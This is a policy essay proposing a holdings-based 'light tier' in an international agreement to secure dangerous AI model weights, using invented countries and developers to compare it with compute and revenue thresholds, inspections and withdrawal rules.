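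In the more recent *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) still relies on compute but acknowledges its limits. The paper assumes a cap on training compute and examines when the agreement's members should relax it. Finke notes that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate guides to risk, and would give accuracy more weight. Choosing between revenue, compute and capability involves the same trade-off.

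*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could get around a compute threshold by training a large model, never deploying it, and distilling it into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. The paper concludes that regulators will eventually have to supplement compute tests with evaluations of what models can do. For weight security, the large model is the greater worry, because it may be more useful to a thief and a rule that applies only on release would miss it.

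### A country that hosts models but trains none

Rowan is an invented country with cheap electricity, several large data centres and no AI developers. Alder rents one of the data centres to serve customers nearby, so a copy of Alder's dangerous model is in Rowan.

An agreement that graded countries by their developers would put Rowan in the lightest tier. A thief could then avoid Alder's well-guarded headquarters and steal the same weights from a data centre in Rowan, which is the weakest-link problem at the level of countries. A test based on the weights a country holds would count the copy in Rowan, regardless of who trained the model.

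Rowan could acquire models in other ways too. A hospital there might license one, or a bankrupt developer's weights might go to a local investor. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that people can download and run advanced open-weight models even in countries that could not develop them. An agreement on weight security could not usefully make Rowan guard open weights, but closed models can also be run outside the country where they were built.

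According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a US framework issued in January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and put closed weights under export control if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. As an export rule, it could have covered a shipment of Alder's weights to Rowan, but it would have missed Birch's model, which is just as dangerous despite taking less compute to train.

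MIRI's limit on chips would also cover Rowan's data centres, because each has far more than 16 H100s. But it would not cover a copy of the weights on a disk in an office with no AI chips.

### A lighter tier based on holdings

The design below is an invented example, with its outline based on the revised Small Quantities Protocol and some details taken from MIRI's draft. "Covered weights" are the weights of a model that has a dangerous ability on an agreed list, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Weights are not covered if the model adds nothing dangerous to what anyone can already download.

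| Step | What a country in the light tier must do | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Have no covered weights on its territory, whoever owns them | Other countries' records of copies sent abroad |
| Initial declaration | List its data centres and advanced closed models within 30 days | Chip sales, electricity use and screening tests |
| Advance notice | Report plans to import covered weights or train a model likely to need cover | A matching notice from the sender, and reports from cloud companies |
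| Inspection | Let inspectors visit sites, test models and read access records | Comparison with the declaration |
| Automatic loss | Take on the full duties when covered weights arrive | The sender's notice and a public list of exempt countries |

The entry test allows no covered copies, because a thief needs only one copy. A model would keep its rating when it crossed a border, so Rowan would not need its own weapons experts to assess Alder's model. Inspectors could compare the copies Alder's government reported sending with those Rowan reported receiving. A stolen copy would be in neither set of records, and Rowan's government might not know the copy was in the country.

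For the initial declaration, officials would have to ask data centres, universities and hospitals which models they hold. A locally made model without a rating would need a short screening test. Rowan could then update the declaration every 90 days, as MIRI's draft requires for chips.

Inspectors could find an undeclared data centre if it were large enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 could escape detection if actively concealed. A thief with 16 H100s would have only 0.16% of the lower figure. The declaration would therefore rarely help inspectors find secret holders, though it would be a good record of honest ones. It could still help to punish concealment, since an informant who could prove that an undeclared copy existed could also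 prove that the declaration was false.

Imports and training would need different notice periods. For imports, the 14 days' notice that MIRI's draft requires for moving chips might be enough time to check a data centre that was already secure. For training, Rowan should give notice as soon as someone decides to build the model, so that there is time to put security in place. The rule would also need to cover fine-tuning and distillation. Cloud companies could report large training jobs, but they would not see a week of fine-tuning on 16 privately owned chips. If someone fine-tuned a stolen copy, there would also be no sender to file a matching notice.

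### What an inspector could find

MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. These are visits to sites where someone suspects a violation. The country must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

This could work for racks of chips, but not for weights. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send out a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. Under RAND's suggested cap of one megabyte per second, only about 4% of the file could leave in 24 hours. Inspectors could not count on such a cap in a light-tier country, so they would need to arrive unannounced or see network records that the operator could not alter.

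The draft also requires both the United States and China to approve each challenge inspection, so either could block one to protect a friendly country. A weight security agreement could avoid this by letting its inspectors make routine visits without a vote.

Once inside, inspectors would have to confirm that the model they were testing was the one the site runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a protected area of the chip to check that the two have the same code and weights. This could let each side keep its secrets, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Most of the methods they review need years more research. They are more hopeful about physical access, which can often replace the missing technology.

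Random visits would seldom find a hidden copy. If Rowan had 40 data centres and one contained stolen weights, five visits a year would give inspectors a one-in-eight chance of entering the right building, where they would still have to find the files. They would be more likely to learn about the copy from someone who knew of it. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them asylum and cancel any contract meant to silence them. But a project that needed only three people and a few machines would have few potential whistleblowers.

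### Losing the exemption without a vote

Under this design, the inspectorate would publish a list of exempt countries, and members would forbid developers to send covered weights to those countries. Alder could not lawfully send its model to Rowan until Rowan had left the light tier and the data centre had passed a security check. This would give Alder and Rowan a commercial reason to report the transfer.

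Rowan would also lose the exemption if it refused an inspection, or if new tests showed that a model already in the country was dangerous. After such a test result, it could have a week to move or delete the weights, just as American laboratories have a week to transfer or destroy anthrax they didn't expect to find.

Changes to the list of dangerous abilities should bind every member at once, to avoid a repeat of the revised nuclear protocol, which some countries took decades to accept. A useful model is MIRI's draft, under which the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

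Returning to the light tier would be harder than leaving it, because a country cannot prove that it kept no copy of a model. Inspectors should therefore keep fuller access to Rowan until the weights no longer need protection, for instance because someone has published a comparable model.

This design would not reliably catch a government that stole a model and hid it. That is a serious weakness if the agreement is meant to stop countries from having dangerous AI, but it matters less if the aim is to stop theft, because the agreement can still make authorised copies harder to steal, which would leave fewer secret copies.

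A stronger objection is that the zero limit could discourage poorer countries from hosting advanced models, leaving them dependent on data centres abroad. The agreement could reduce this risk by applying the full duties only to sites that hold covered weights, so that hosting one data centre would not subject every laboratory in Rowan to inspections. Richer members could also help pay for the data centre's security. Scholefield and colleagues think that sharing the benefits of AI and offering access to trade are among the most promising ways to persuade countries to join.

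### The same design with a revenue test

The agreement could instead put a country in the light tier if no AI developer based there had more than $500 million in annual revenue, the figure in California's law. Inspectors could check this from company accounts without entering a data centre, but the rule would often sort countries very differently.

| Event | Revenue test | Holdings test |
|---|---|---|
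| Alder rents a data centre in Rowan | Rowan keeps the light tier | Full duties at the data centre |
| Alder moves its headquarters but leaves its weights behind | The duties may follow the headquarters | The duties stay with the weights |
| Alder splits its $2 billion business among five countries, with $400 million in each | All five may qualify for the light tier | Full duties wherever there is a copy |
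| Birch moves to Rowan with its model | Light tier before and after | Rowan loses the exemption when the weights arrive |
| A government hides a stolen copy | No effect on its tier | No effect until someone finds the copy |

Adding up the revenue of affiliated companies, as California does, is fairly easy when one regulator can see all the accounts. Across borders, a revenue rule would need ownership records from several governments, some of which might prefer to keep them secret. It would also have to specify which country a group's combined revenue belongs to. A holdings test avoids both problems because inspectors only need to know where the copies are. Splitting Alder into five companies could increase the total burden if each kept its own copy.

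Companies could try to evade a holdings test by splitting the model instead. Alder might keep half of the model's layers in Rowan and the rest in a neighbouring country, then claim that neither country had a usable copy. The agreement should treat each half as a covered copy if the two work together. MIRI's draft closes similar loopholes by forbidding countries to break up clusters of chips to avoid monitoring. If a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third, the draft's research rules also hold each country responsible for its own part.

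Splitting the files can still improve security, because a thief would have to rob both sites. Inspectors could give Alder credit for this when judging whether it met the required security level, without exempting either half.

Under a holdings test, a developer would gain nothing by moving from one member country to another, but it could escape either test by moving to a country outside the agreement. Members could ban transfers of covered weights to such countries, but customs officers cannot stop a file sent over the internet. One proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would make countries restrict trade in AI products with any uncertified country. Such restrictions would put more pressure than a transfer ban on a firm that needed foreign customers, but they would not deter a state-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

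A whole country can leave the agreement too. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the country must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Either period would be long enough to copy every model in the country many times. If Rowan announced that it was leaving, Alder should be free to delete its weights there the same day, even if its contract with the data centre had years left.
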